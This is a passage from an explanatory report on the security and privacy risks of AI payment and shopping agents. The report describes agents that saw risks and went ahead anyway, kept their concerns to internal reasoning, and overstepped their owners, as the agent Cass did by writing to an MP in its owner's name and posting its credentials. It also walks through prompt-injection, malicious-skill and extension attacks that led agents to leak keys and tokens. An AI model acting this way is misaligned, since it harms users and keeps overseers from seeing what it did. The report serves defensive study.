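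Fake shops were among the more effective scams. Agents went ahead with 28% of the scams that involved a payment but only 2% of those that requested credentials, card details or access to a wallet. Compared with the results of Roy and colleagues, this suggests that newer models are much less likely to reveal secrets, though the two studies used different sites and tasks. The 2% rate also limits how much a payment token can help, because these agents rarely gave card numbers to scammers anyway.

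In 45% of the runs that ended in deception, the agent mentioned a specific risk and then went ahead. One agent questioned a $150 rental deposit to a private owner, then sent it even though the site said the deposit would not count towards the rent. Agents that continued despite a concern usually gave the user's request as their reason, and some treated a spending limit as approval for unexpected fees. For example, an agent allowed to spend $120 on shoes might accept a $15 "release fee" because the total is still under $120. Other agents read the same kind of request as a limit and stopped.

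The agents identified 97% of the scams when Wu and colleagues asked them directly whether a site was a scam, including 95% of the sites that had deceived them earlier. They could evidently recognise most of the fraud, but often did not check for it while working on another task. Adding a one-sentence warning to the user's request that some websites may be scams reduced deception by 24 percentage points across the three models the researchers tried it on, which removed most of the failures. It also reduced task completion on legitimate sites by 3 points. Telling the agents that their payments were real and irreversible made almost no difference.

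An agent builder could add this warning to every task with almost no effort. It may work less well outside the test, because the test sites did not change in response to the warning, whereas Guardio's pet shop improved with every refusal. Every test site also displayed a sign of fraud in advance, which the researchers had to add to about half of them. In practice, a fake shop may show no sign of fraud until the order fails to arrive.

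Wu and colleagues tested mostly small, cheap models in a simple browser agent, so the strongest models of late 2026 may do better. No one seems to have publicly tested Dots or Muse on fraudulent shops. Dots users confirm each purchase, which gives them a chance to catch a bad one, but they may not learn what the agent noticed. Deceived agents noted a specific concern in 220 runs, and in 164 of those the concern appeared only in the agent's internal reasoning, not in any message it wrote.

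## How passwords, keys and tokens leak from an agent

A model can copy any secret in its context into whatever it writes next. Builders can tell or train a model to keep passwords private, which makes disclosure less likely but can't rule it out. An agent can leak card details by typing them into a fake shop, but secrets can also leak in other ways, some of which involve no attacker.

### Routes out of the agent

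The code on a web page can read a form field as soon as an agent fills it in and send the contents to the site's owner. A user who then refuses to approve the submission may be too late to prevent the leak.

An agent can also put a secret in an email or chat message. Kaspersky's *Don't get pinched* describes a demonstration on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and can control through chat apps. Matvey Kukuy, who heads Archestra.AI, sent an email with planted instructions to the agent's inbox and then asked the agent to check the mail. The agent handed over a private key from the computer.

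As in PromptArmor's attack on Antigravity, an agent can also leak a secret by including it in the address of a link it opens or an image it loads. If the image is a single transparent pixel, the user won't see it.

Less obviously, passwords can also leak through logs and conversation histories. In *Claude “Hacked” My Website (But It Didn’t Go Rogue)*, Furze describes how Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, created a password for itself with full permissions while building a tool to send drafts to Furze's WordPress site. The password then appeared unmasked in the agent's output. Programs often save such output in log files, which developers may share with colleagues or attach to bug reports. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that a quick search found hundreds of OpenClaw servers exposed online, from which an outsider could download months of private messages and attachments. Those messages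 would include any password a user had typed into a chat.

An agent may also copy a secret to a page that the attacker can open. TrendAI's *Pwning Agentic AI Part II* describes a test agent that read support tickets from a database and replied in comments that customers could see. The database also held session tokens and API keys. A ticket with planted instructions made the agent look these up and post them in a comment. The database tool was supposed to be read-only, but it had a known flaw that let the agent write. None of the secrets was in the agent's context when the attack began, so a builder has to treat everything an agent can look up as exposed.

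An agent in a signed-in browser can also leak credentials. In a test by the security company LayerX, six AI browsing agents fetched login details for a remote computer from a user's GitHub account and passed them to the attacker. The Next Web's *“BioShocking” tricks AI browsers into leaking your passwords* reports that none of the six flagged the theft and that the file used in the test was harmless.

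An outside tool receives whatever the model sends it. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) describes an add-on that routed an agent's financial queries through the attacker's server. The attacker could collect any session tokens in those queries without planting further instructions.

### Card numbers that stay in memory

Suppose a user types a card number into the conversation so that an agent can buy running shoes. The number stays in the conversation after the purchase, and the harness normally sends the conversation to the model again on every turn. If the user next asks the agent to compare hotels, the card number is in the context while the agent reads pages written by strangers. Re-sending the conversation can also be expensive. In *A Postscript about Claude Mythos*, tapen notes that Cass, an OpenClaw agent that the mathematician Hannah Fry built for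 a video, spent more than $100 in fees on a failed attempt to buy paperclips because it re-sent the entire chat history for each decision.

Starting a new conversation would help, unless the agent has saved the card number in long-term memory. OpenClaw keeps such memory in files and also takes daily notes, according to *Phishing the agent* (Kirk and Daly, 2026). If the notes on the shoe purchase include the card number, it can return to the context weeks later, when the agent is summarizing an email, so the attacker need not have been involved in the purchase. Deleting the original chat message may not help, because the notes hold a separate copy and the agent's builder may hold others.

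OpenClaw can also store secrets in its unencrypted settings file, which the agent can read. Kirk and Daly, who work for the identity-management company Okta, recommend using a password manager instead. Some password managers now work directly with agents. Since July 2026, 1Password has been able to sign Claude in to websites without showing it the password, according to IBTimes UK's *1Password Lets Claude AI Log In to Your Accounts* (2026).

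### A pie shop's form and a whole store of credentials

An agent can leak credentials even when nobody is trying to steal them. In one of the tests that Kirk and Daly published in April 2026, they built a website for a fictional pie business, with a form asking for an email address and other routine customer details, and told an OpenClaw agent to fill it in. The agent entered its whole store of credentials in the email field as a comma-separated list, including email addresses, passwords, API keys and access tokens for GitHub.

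The agent ran on dolphin-mistral:7b, a small model whose makers left out the usual training to refuse harmful requests. Its instructions mentioned its access to a tool for managing credentials but did not tell it to reveal credentials. Kirk and Daly do not report how many times they ran the test.

The result is therefore poor evidence about Dots, Muse or any other agent on a leading model. It is also unclear whether missing safety training caused the leak, because a model this small may have misunderstood what the field was for. Repeating the test with a model of the same size that had ordinary safety training would have helped separate the two explanations. The set-up is a concern for agents on better models too. If a model can retrieve every credential at once, only its own judgment keeps them out of the forms it fills in. Software that supplied only the email address would have prevented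 this leak.

Kirk and Daly also got secrets out of agents running on Anthropic's Claude, but under a different assumption. In one test, an attacker had taken over the Telegram account through which the user controlled the agent. The agent agreed that it would be a security risk to post a refresh token (which software can exchange for new access tokens) in the chat, so it displayed the token on the computer's screen instead. The attacker then reset the agent, erasing the conversation on which its caution had depended, and asked for a screenshot. The agent posted one in the chat with the token visible.

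In that test the agent believed it was obeying its owner, so the result is little evidence of what a stranger could achieve through a web page. Claude models refused in several other tests. One acknowledged that it had live credentials in its context and refused to write code that would have exposed them. In another test, an agent gave out a token for a test Gmail account and only then warned the user to cancel it.

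### Cass and the stranger in the group chat

Hannah Fry's AI agent, Cass, disclosed its secrets to someone it had been warned about. Fry built Cass with the software engineer Brendan Maginnis. They gave it email, social media accounts and a payment card, and let it run for about two weeks to show what it could do. Human Resources Director's *An AI agent gave out confidential information to save itself* (2026) describes the results, which Fry presented on her YouTube channel. *Hannah Fry tries an AI agent* (2026), a blog post from 29 May, dates the video to May.

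Cass often did more than its owners had asked. When told to report a pothole, it filed a complaint and then wrote to Fry's member of parliament, signing the letter with Fry's name.

The leak happened in a WhatsApp group. The team introduced a software engineer called George and told Cass not to share anything sensitive with him. George was actually Fry, using another phone number. He claimed that Cass's memory was about to be wiped and that Cass would have to disclose everything to restore it. Cass gave him its API keys, usernames and passwords, then posted them on a public website.

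This was a single demonstration staged for a video, so it cannot show how often such a trick would work. Headlines about an agent trying to "save itself" also overstate the evidence. Cass may have believed that disclosing secrets would protect its owners' data, or it may have just followed a confident instruction from a member of the group. The owners' rule against sharing secrets with George was only a sentence in the same context as George's story.

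In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Cui and colleagues gave OpenClaw agents simulated personal data and a chat server. Futurism's *That Escalated Quickly* reports that some of the agents obeyed impersonators and leaked sensitive information.

A larger public test had the opposite result. Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email an OpenClaw agent and try to make it reveal a secret. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and none succeeded, according to Willison (2026). The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and had explicit rules against revealing credentials in response to anything in an email. If the attempts had been independent and equally strong, zero successes in 6,000 would put the success rate of a single email below about 0.05%, with 95% confidence.

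Cass also had a rule against disclosure, so a rule alone doesn't explain why one agent resisted and the other did not. Irarrázaval (2026), in *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News*, thinks the model's strength was probably the main reason and would expect smaller models to resist less well. Irarrázaval also considers an attacker who patiently exchanges 20 emails with an agent more dangerous than one who sends 20 variations at once. George's deception took place in a conversation, so the low rate for single emails may not apply to it.

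### Skills that share the agent's access

Users can also let an attacker in by installing a skill, an add-on that gives an agent a new ability, such as making presentations or working with a payment service. A skill is a folder with a file of written instructions and often some scripts. The agent first sees only the skill's name and a short description. When a task seems to call for the skill, the agent reads the full instructions and may run the scripts.

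*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains how a skill written by a stranger gets the same access as the agent. Once the user approves the skill, it can read and write files, download code and open network connections without asking again. The standard doesn't require authors to declare what access their skills need, and the major community marketplaces don't require a security review. The danger depends on where the skill runs. A skill runs in a closed-off environment when a developer uses it through Anthropic's online service, but it can have the user's full rights on a computer running Claude Code.

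A malicious skill can attack through its scripts or its instructions. The instructions are especially hard to filter because a skill consists of commands, so a malicious command doesn't stand out as it would in a shoe review. *SKILL-INJECT* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents obey a harmful command hidden among useful ones. The researchers added malicious instructions to 23 skills and paired them with ordinary tasks, making 202 test cases. In 76 cases the instruction was plainly harmful, such as deleting all files. In the other 126 it could have been legitimate in some workplaces, such as backing up each finished presentation to an outside server.

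Agents followed the plainly harmful instructions in 8.5% of runs with Claude Haiku 4.5, 15.9% with Claude Opus 4.5 and 68.3% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini. The smallest Claude model did best, so larger models were not always less susceptible. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

The rates for the ambiguous instructions were higher, from 41% to 79%, but are harder to interpret. An agent that backs up a file as its skill directs has made a clear mistake only if someone has told it not to make such transfers. Schmotz and colleagues therefore repeated the cases with a rule against the action in the agent's instructions. Across three models, the average rate fell from 46.8% to 26.1%. When the attacker also added a sentence to the skill's short description, which the agent reads before starting the task, the rate with the rule was 43.7%. The rule helped in both cases, but the added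 sentence offset most of its effect.

Hiding the harmful step in a script worked even better. For the ambiguous cases, the rate was 71.8% with scripts, often because the model ran the script without checking it, compared with 53.8% with plain text. Real attackers also seem to prefer code. *MalSkillBench* (2026) collected 703 confirmed malicious skills from the marketplace ClawHub, and the large majority attacked through code. Only 50 accounts had published them, so a marketplace could remove many by banning a few publishers, although the count doesn't show how quickly those publishers could return.

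### How many skills are dangerous

In *Agent Skills in the Wild*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a scanner on 31,132 skills and found at least one weakness in 26.1% of them, the figure that researchers quote most often. They had collected 42,447 skills from two marketplaces in December 2025, then removed duplicates, deleted skills and other unsuitable entries.

The quarter of skills that Liu and colleagues flagged includes careless code as well as deliberate attacks, and their scanner cannot reliably tell the two apart. A skill can be flagged for requesting more access than it needs. The scanner found signs of data exfiltration in 13.3% of skills, but sending data to an outside service can be a normal part of a skill's work. Stronger signs of malice, such as hidden instructions or code that gathers credentials, appeared in 5.2% of skills, though even these are not confirmed attacks.

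Scanner errors probably make little difference to the total. When the researchers tested the scanner on skills they had labelled by hand, 86.7% of the skills it flagged had a weakness, and it found 82.5% of the skills that had one. If the same rates hold for the whole collection, about 27% of the skills have a weakness. A bigger uncertainty is that the researchers had to leave out 7,353 skills whose files were no longer online, and marketplaces or authors may have removed some of these because they were malicious.

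Studies that checked each skill individually to confirm it was malicious report fewer malicious skills, but they show what the attackers wanted. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* classifies 82 skills that hid an attack behind a harmless purpose. The largest group, 35 skills, stole credentials and other secrets, typically by searching the computer for key files and sending them to the attacker. Another 34 installed malicious software. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) found that 37.3% of 83 malicious skills combined several kinds of attack. One was presented as a system administration helper but copied a private key, recorded keystrokes and used the computer to mine cryptocurrency.

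Li, Wu and colleagues cite a campaign in February 2026 that involved at least 1,184 such skills in one marketplace. Another campaign, in July, reached more than 1.7 million installations and collected keys to remote computers, cloud credentials and tokens for publishing software. Some of those installations were on machines that automatically build and test software and may install the same package many times, so the number of installations is not the number of victims.

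### A forged click in Claude for Chrome

A browser agent also shares the browser with other extensions. Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's extension that lets Claude use websites, works in the user's signed-in accounts. In April 2026 LayerX found that the extension accepted commands from any script running on the claude.ai page, including scripts from other extensions. A rogue extension with no special permissions could use this flaw, which LayerX named ClaudeBleed, to direct Claude in Gmail, Google Drive and GitHub.

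Anthropic responded in May by limiting such outside commands to nine fixed tasks, three of which read the user's Gmail, latest Google document and calendar. In July, Manifold Security reported that another extension could still start these tasks. The Claude extension starts a task after a click on a certain button on claude.ai, but does not check whether a person or a program clicked. A rogue extension that can run a script on that page can therefore create the button and click it. The Hacker News (2026) examined the current version and confirmed the weakness.

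By default, the user has to approve the task before Claude reads anything, but in a mode called "Act without asking", the task starts without approval. The attacker cannot change the wording of the nine tasks, and Manifold demonstrated how to start one but not how to get the user's mail out afterwards. However, the Gmail task makes Claude read messages from strangers, so an attacker who had also emailed the user instructions for Claude could choose when Claude read them.

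Manifold had reported the problem on 21 May. Anthropic acknowledged the report the next day and then closed it, because it was already tracking the underlying problem under the ClaudeBleed report, which it said "remains open pending a complete fix". But that report was marked resolved before 9 June, and the code was unchanged in the version Manifold checked on 7 July. Manifold also reported that an internal web address could open Claude's side panel with permission checks switched off. Anthropic answered that only the extension sets this option, for tasks the user has already told it to run unattended. The Hacker News agrees that no outsider could use that address directly, but another flaw might expose it.

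As of 14 July, Anthropic had not released a patch or responded publicly. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* advises users to turn off "Act without asking". This restores the approval step, but another extension can still forge the click.

### Why a stolen token can do more harm than a stolen card

A thief with a stolen session cookie or access token may be able to open a mailbox, a document store or a company's code. A cardholder can usually dispute a thief's charges, but there is no similar way to undo the copying of private files.

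A thief who copies a session cookie usually doesn't need the password. One of Kirk and Daly's agents opened a separate browser to search the social network X and found that the browser wasn't signed in. The agent then accepted a suggestion to copy the cookies from the user's own browser. The attempt failed for technical reasons, but a thief could use the same method.

A stolen token can also outlast the task that exposed it. An access token may expire after an hour, but software with a refresh token can keep getting new ones without asking the user. Agents disclosed refresh tokens in two of the Okta tests, one of them for a Gmail account. A thief who copies such a token may be able to keep reading the mailbox until the user or the service cancels the token. Closing the agent or deleting the conversation does not cancel it, and changing the password does so only on some services.

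Flaws in browser agents can expose tokens without any mistake by the model. VPNCentral's *Claude Chrome extension flaw enabled zero-click prompt injection attacks* reports that the security company Koi found a flaw, since patched, that could have let a malicious website steal Gmail access tokens. The user may not notice such a theft, because a thief who only reads their mail leaves no charge on their bank statement.

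The danger of a leaked token depends on what it permits and how long it lasts. A token that only lets software read a calendar for an hour is worth less to most thieves than a card with a high limit. The worst case is a long-lived token with broad permissions, and an agent that handles mail, files and purchases for weeks without supervision may need several.

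## What agent builders can do with the data that passes through them

Even when no attacker deceives it, an agent passes its user's data to several companies. When the user orders running shoes, the agent builder receives the request, the delivery address and perhaps some of the user's email, and often passes them on to other companies. Contracts, privacy policies and the law determine what these companies may do with the data, but the user rarely sees how they use it.

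### Where the shoe order goes

Suppose a small company makes the shopping agent and pays a larger one for the use of its model. Vekaria, Canino and colleagues (2025), in *Big Help or Big Brother?*, audited ten popular AI browser assistants and found a similar arrangement in nine of them. The user's question went to the builder's server, which then called a language model. An order placed through such an agent can leave data in five places:

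| Place | What the company or software there can see | What it may keep |
|---|---|---|
| User's device | The pages the agent opens, including signed-in ones | Session cookies, chat history |
| Builder's servers | The request, page text or screenshots, any mail the agent reads, the address, the order | All of this, plus access tokens for connected accounts |
| Model provider | The context on every turn, so most of the same text and images | Logs, for as long as its contract with the builder allows |
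| Outside tools | Whatever the model sends them, such as a shoe size or a postcode | Their own records, under their own policies |
| Merchant | Name, address, order, payment token | Order history |

The agent builder usually has the most access to the user's data. For the agent to check for a delivery notice next week while the user is asleep, the builder has to store a token that opens the user's mailbox. The model provider doesn't need that token, but it may receive the emails themselves, and the name and address in the context identify the user.

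Users can't see some of the recipients of their data. Vekaria and colleagues saw one assistant, Merlin, send users' questions word for word to Google Analytics, a service that measures how people use websites and apps.

The merchant may learn more than the order form requests, a problem the browser company Brave calls "agentic oversharing." *AgentTell* (2026) examines a subtler leak, in which a website infers an unstated private fact from how the agent behaves there. Its test cases, which use invented people and sites, include inferring the user's health provider and source of credit.

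A user who wants to know what an agent builder can do with their data may mistakenly read the model provider's privacy policy. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that these policies often treat add-ons and apps built on the provider's models as separate cases and set out how far the policy applies to them. The shoe buyer's agreement is with the builder, which has its own agreement with the model provider. *Position* (2025) argues that such "wrapper" apps add another layer that people cannot see through.

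### What browser assistants send to their builders

Vekaria and colleagues opened ten public websites and ten private ones, such as a mailbox, a bank and a health portal. They asked each assistant they tested to summarize every page and answer a follow-up question, and recorded what data left the browser. Several assistants sent their builders the full text of private pages, including medical histories and university grades.

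An assistant has to read a page to summarize it, so sending the page to a server is not in itself misuse. Merlin also collected what the user had typed into forms, including a social security number on a tax-refund page. None of the other nine assistants did this. The researchers didn't test a checkout page, but Merlin might well have collected a card number typed into one.

The assistants did worse on the bank page. They mostly missed or misreported the transaction amounts and the last four digits of the card because their software failed to read some elements. That is a weak protection, since a better page reader would remove it.

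Some assistants also profiled the user. The researchers posed as a rich young man in southern California who liked horses, and revealed these facts through ordinary searches. Four assistants could then report the man's location, age, gender, wealth and interests, and used them to suggest holidays. A shopping agent could use a similar profile to decide which shoes to recommend, or at what price, though the researchers did not look for this.

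Network traffic shows what data leaves a browser but not what the company does with it afterwards. The assistants also dated from early 2025, and people used them mainly to search and summarize. In *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents* (2025), Ukani, Haddadi and colleagues tested eight products that can also act on websites. The eight, listed in Help Net Security's *Browser agents don't always respect your privacy choices*, include ChatGPT Agent, Comet and Claude for Chrome. The researchers found 30 vulnerabilities, some of which involved agents entering sensitive personal data into forms.

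### Sharing that the privacy policy allows

The best-documented case of large-scale sharing involves third-party browser extensions that captured AI chats. In December 2025, Koi reported that Urban VPN Proxy, a free extension advertised as protecting privacy, was copying its users' conversations with ten AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Koi found the same code in seven more extensions from the same publisher. Together they had over 8 million users, counting each person once for every extension they had.

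The extension ran a script in the chat page that captured every question and answer before the browser displayed them, then sent them to the publisher's servers. The copying continued when the VPN was off, and users could stop it only by removing the extension. It began with an update on 9 July 2025, which browsers installed automatically.

The publisher had disclosed much of this in its privacy policy. It said there that it collected AI prompts and answers, that it shared browsing data with BiScience, an affiliated data broker, and that it disclosed prompts "for marketing analytics purposes". But in the Chrome store, where people decide whether to install an extension, it declared that it did not sell users' data to third parties outside approved uses. People who had installed the extension before the update never saw the consent screen that mentioned AI chats.

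Koi, which sells tools for detecting such extensions, established the copying from the code. The evidence for the sharing is the publisher's policy, and Koi doesn't name a customer that received anyone's conversations. Urban VPN had to intercept the chats because it was not an agent builder. A builder receives them in its normal work, so it could share them without any special code on the user's computer.

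Add-ons for ChatGPT often did not clearly disclose what data they collected. *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems* (2024) examined 4,592 Actions, which let customised versions of ChatGPT call outside services. Nearly half collected five or more items of data, and only 5.8% clearly disclosed what they collected. *Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs* (2025) used a language model to judge whether add-ons needed each item of data they collected, and lists some that took data they did not need.

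A shopper who wants to check the terms may have to read more than the privacy policy. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) looked at six American chatbot developers and found that all of them spread their rules on chat data across several documents besides the main privacy policy. There seems to be no public case of a payment agent's builder selling its users' order histories, but the fear is reasonable given how the add-ons behaved.

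### Use that breaks a builder's promises

Sometimes a company's conduct contradicts its own statements. One assistant in the browser-assistant audit, Harpa, was listed on the Chrome store as not collecting or selling user data, but Vekaria and colleagues watched it send health records, academic records and personal messages to its server. Harpa might have deleted the data at once and not counted this as collecting it, but few users would read the promise that way. Some of the ChatGPT Actions collected passwords, which OpenAI's rules for Actions prohibited.

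The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has punished similar conduct outside AI. In 2024 it ordered the antivirus company Avast to pay $16.5 million for selling browsing records gathered through software advertised as protection against tracking. A subsidiary sold the records to more than 100 buyers. Outsiders can watch data leave a browser, as the auditors did, but they usually need a leak, an insider or an investigator with legal powers to learn what the company then does with it. The small number of known cases is therefore weak evidence that such misuse is rare.

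### Character.AI's conversations in bankruptcy

A builder can also keep every promise and then go out of business. A US bankruptcy court could treat its records in much the same way as those of Character.AI, a companion service that let people hold long conversations with invented characters. Character.AI's archive consists of intimate conversations, while a payment agent's would contain orders and access tokens.

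The company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Later that month, the US Department of Justice office that oversees bankruptcies asked for a privacy ombudsman to advise the court. *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026) reports that, in its filing, the office called the company's privacy policy "ambiguous" and noted that it allowed the transfer of personal data if the company was sold. The company had updated the policy on 1 July, when it was already looking for a buyer. Meanwhile, its chatbot told users who asked that their conversations were confidential and would not be shared without their permission.

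*Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) describes a $10 million contract that Character.AI signed on 16 November with a company called Smirks and Pangs. The seller made promises about user consent and age checks, but these expired when the sale closed, and the buyer made no privacy commitments for the period afterward. The contract also required a court order that let the chats move without anyone's further consent and that imposed no duties the buyer had not accepted.

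A coalition of 42 state attorneys general objected to the sale of Character.AI's user chats. The archive covers more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, and includes internet addresses and other metadata, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026). The attorneys general argued that the buyer would not have to honour the existing privacy policy, that users could not delete their data before the transfer, and that nothing prevented a resale (TechSpot, *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*, 2026). They also said the company had promised never to sell users' data (Constantin, *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*, 2026).

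The terms had changed somewhat by the end of the auction. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company's statement of 2 December, names Smirks and Pangs as the winner with a bid of over $32 million. User data moves with the platform so that people can keep their accounts and chat histories, but the accounts and data of under-18s do not. The company says the deal is not a sale of user data to a data buyer, because the new owner will run the service.

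Excluding minors addresses one of the states' complaints, except for children the company has recorded as adults. The statement doesn't mention a ban on resale or a chance for adults to delete their chats before the transfer. It says the buyer is committed to high privacy standards, but a press statement binds a buyer less firmly than a contract or court order would.

Lawyers and advocates disagree about what the buyer would owe users without such an order. Sydney Saubestre of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Smalley that a buyer would be bound by the old policy until users consented to a new one. The attorneys general complained that nothing in the plan required this. The court may settle the point at its hearing on 7 and 8 December. *Keeping Kids Safe* (Nguyen, 2026) reports that Oregon's attorney general secured a court-appointed monitor for the sale, so the court has independent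 advice.

If a shopping agent is sold, the new owner could receive several years of users' orders, along with tokens that still open their mailboxes. Users who heard about the sale in time could cancel the tokens at their mail service, but they would have no similar way to withdraw their purchase history.

### Theft from a builder's servers

A builder's server holds many users' tokens, so a single break-in can expose them all, whereas a malicious skill robs one user at a time. In August 2025, thieves stole the access tokens that connected Drift, an AI sales chatbot owned by Salesloft, to its customers' accounts at Salesforce, where those companies store sales records. The thieves used the tokens to copy data in bulk, then searched it for passwords and keys. Google's security researchers estimated that the theft might have affected more than 700 organisations.

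The attackers did not have to deceive the Drift chatbot, and its customers could have lost their data even if they had done everything right. Drift served businesses and did not make purchases for anyone. No comparable theft from the builder of a consumer payment agent seems to have come to light, but such a builder stores the same kind of tokens, so the Drift theft is a close precedent for this risk.

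If the card stays in a wallet run by someone else, a thief who steals data from the agent's builder would not get the card number, but could still get the orders, addresses, mail and tokens.

### Why a purchase history gets less protection than a card number

The card companies' Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard applies by contract to businesses that store, process or transmit card data, but it doesn't cover records of what the customer bought. Once the bank has approved a payment, a merchant may not keep the card's security code, even encrypted. It may store the card number only if it has a reason to, and must make the stored number unreadable to a thief. A builder could therefore break the standard by accident if its logs keep a card number and code that a user typed into the chat.

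Privacy law does cover purchases, but in the United States less strongly. The California Consumer Privacy Act lists purchase histories as personal information, so Californians can ask a business to disclose or delete them and can opt out of their sale. Three features of the law weaken this protection for the shoe buyer:

- It applies only to businesses above certain sizes, for example those with revenue of more than about $26 million a year or with data on at least 100,000 Californian consumers or households. A new agent builder may be too small.
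- It puts a card number with its security code in a class of sensitive data with extra limits on use, but not an ordinary purchase history. Californians can also sue over a careless breach that exposes their name with such a card number and code, whereas an ordinary list of purchases does not give them that right.
- A transfer to a company that takes over the business in a merger or bankruptcy does not count as a sale, so the right to opt out of sales does not prevent it. The new owner must notify users before using their data in ways materially inconsistent with what they were told.

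The United States has no general federal privacy law to fill these gaps. The FTC can act against deceptive practices, so the main test is whether a company keeps its own promises. In 2000 it sued Toysmart, a failed online toy shop that tried to sell its customer list after promising never to share it. Congress later required an ombudsman when a bankrupt company wants to sell personal data against its own privacy policy. Many policies reserve the right to transfer data from the start, which gives the FTC and an ombudsman less to object to.

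The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation covers any information about an identifiable person, so it applies to a shoe order as well as a card number. A builder needs a legal ground and a stated purpose for collecting the order, may collect only the data that purpose requires, and must delete it when it is no longer needed. If the model provider processes the data on the builder's behalf, a contract must require the provider to follow the builder's instructions. Health data gets extra protection, and in 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that it includes online orders for medicines sold only in pharmacies.

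When the retailer American Signature went bankrupt, its sale agreement treated the two kinds of data differently. Bondoro's *American Signature*, a summary of the agreement, says that customers' personal data could pass to the buyer if customers were notified and could opt out. The seller had to delete card numbers, Social Security numbers and other financial information.

Nobody can replace a leaked purchase history the way a bank replaces a card. Orders can reveal a pregnancy, an illness or a planned absence from home. Removing the name may not help much, because the remaining details can often identify the person.

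### Why builders keep data and how they could keep less

A builder has good reasons to store some of this data. An agent that claims refunds when prices drop has to know what the user bought and when. If a user disputes a charge, the builder needs a record of what the user requested and approved. Engineers also need logs to find out why an agent ordered the wrong size, and to spot attacks. These reasons justify keeping the order record for as long as a return or dispute is possible, but they are a poor justification for keeping every screenshot and email the agent saw.

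Deleting data early is the most dependable protection, because nobody can sell, transfer or steal data that no longer exists. But courts can stop a company from deleting data. In May 2025, the court hearing The New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve conversations it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI said the order did not affect business customers whose agreements already kept it from storing their requests. A builder with such an agreement therefore gave its users better protection than one that relied on OpenAI to delete requests later.

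The builder's contract with the model provider can forbid the provider from training models on users' data. But the contract doesn't limit what the builder keeps on its own servers, and users usually can't check whether either company complies.

Some designs keep the data from reaching the builder at all. In the browser-assistant audit, ChatGPT for Google sent questions from the user's browser to OpenAI without passing them through its builder's server. Perplexity's assistant sent its server only the address of the page to summarize, and the server fetched the page itself. The server could read a public shop that way but not a signed-in mailbox. That limit would be too restrictive for an agent that has to buy something from the user's account. Another assistant, Wiseone, asked for permission on each new website.

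Running the model on the user's own device would keep data from both the builder's server and the model provider, although the merchant would still see the order. But phones and laptops can run only fairly small models. In tests by Khodayari and colleagues, smaller models were the most likely to follow instructions planted in web pages, so keeping data from the builder this way might make it easier for a stranger to steal from the user. A builder could instead have a small model on the device remove names, addresses and unrelated mail before a stronger model elsewhere chooses what to buy.

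## Signed payment authorisations and what they leave unprotected

Keeping data away from the agent builder protects the user's privacy but doesn't help a shop or a bank decide whether the user agreed to a purchase. A shop normally treats a person typing a card number into a checkout page as consent, but when an agent orders running shoes, the shop needs other evidence that someone entitled to use the card wanted those shoes at that price.

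The two main tools that payment companies have developed to secure agents' payments are payment tokens, which limit what an agent can charge to a card, and mandates, which are digitally signed records of what the user has authorised. Ordinary software checks both by fixed rules, so a planted review cannot make it accept an invalid payment, but the review can still lead the agent to request a valid payment to the wrong shop.

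### How a payment token replaces a card number

A payment token looks like a card number to the shop's software, but it only refers to a card, and the card network keeps the record that links the two. When the shop submits the token, the network finds the real card, checks the payment against the token's limits and forwards it to the bank that issued the card. The limits might allow payments to only one shop, up to a total of $120, within the next hour.

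A bank that receives a token for a $110 payment can confirm that the token is valid and that the amount is within its limit, but the token doesn't show whether the user asked for shoes, chose the shop or saw the price.

### How a signature ties an approval to one basket

A digital signature uses two keys. The signer keeps a private key secret and gives others the matching public key. Software uses the private key to compute a signature from a document, and anyone with the public key can check the signature against the document. If someone alters the document afterwards, the check fails.

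A hash is a short string that software computes from a document of any length. Changing a basket's price from $110 to $111 produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two baskets with the same hash. Other documents can therefore include the hash in place of the basket.

To tie an approval to one basket, the shop first lists the shoes, the price and the delivery terms, and signs the list. The user's approval includes the hash of that list and has its own signature. If the shop later claims that the user approved two pairs for $220, anyone can hash that basket and see that the result doesn't match the hash in the approval.

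In Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard for purchases by agents, payment companies need only a hash of the approved basket to confirm that a payment belongs to it, so they don't learn what the user bought. But a shop's catalogue is public, so someone could hash every likely basket and look for a match. To prevent this, the current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, requires a type of signature that adds a random element to the signed basket.

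### The shoe purchase with the user present

Google announced AP2 in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body best known for passkeys. The alliance's working groups are continuing to standardise the protocol. *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can prevent prompt injection, so the protocol treats every language model involved in a purchase as a potential attacker.

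AP2 uses two mandates. The Checkout Mandate tells the shop what the user has agreed to buy. The Payment Mandate tells the payment companies how much the user will pay, to whom and with which card. Five roles handle them:

| Role | Part in the shoe purchase | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping agent | Finds the shoes, fills the basket, drafts and delivers the mandates | The other roles must not rely on its judgment |
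| Trusted surface | Shows the user the drafts and obtains a signature | That the user consents, for example with a fingerprint |
| Merchant | Signs the basket and ships the shoes | That the Checkout Mandate is genuine and matches its basket |
| Credential provider, such as a wallet | Supplies the payment token | That the Payment Mandate is genuine and allows this payment |
| Merchant's payment processor | Charges the card | That the token belongs to this basket |

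The trusted surface must be ordinary software with no language model in it. The other roles may use models, but their checks have to run in ordinary code.

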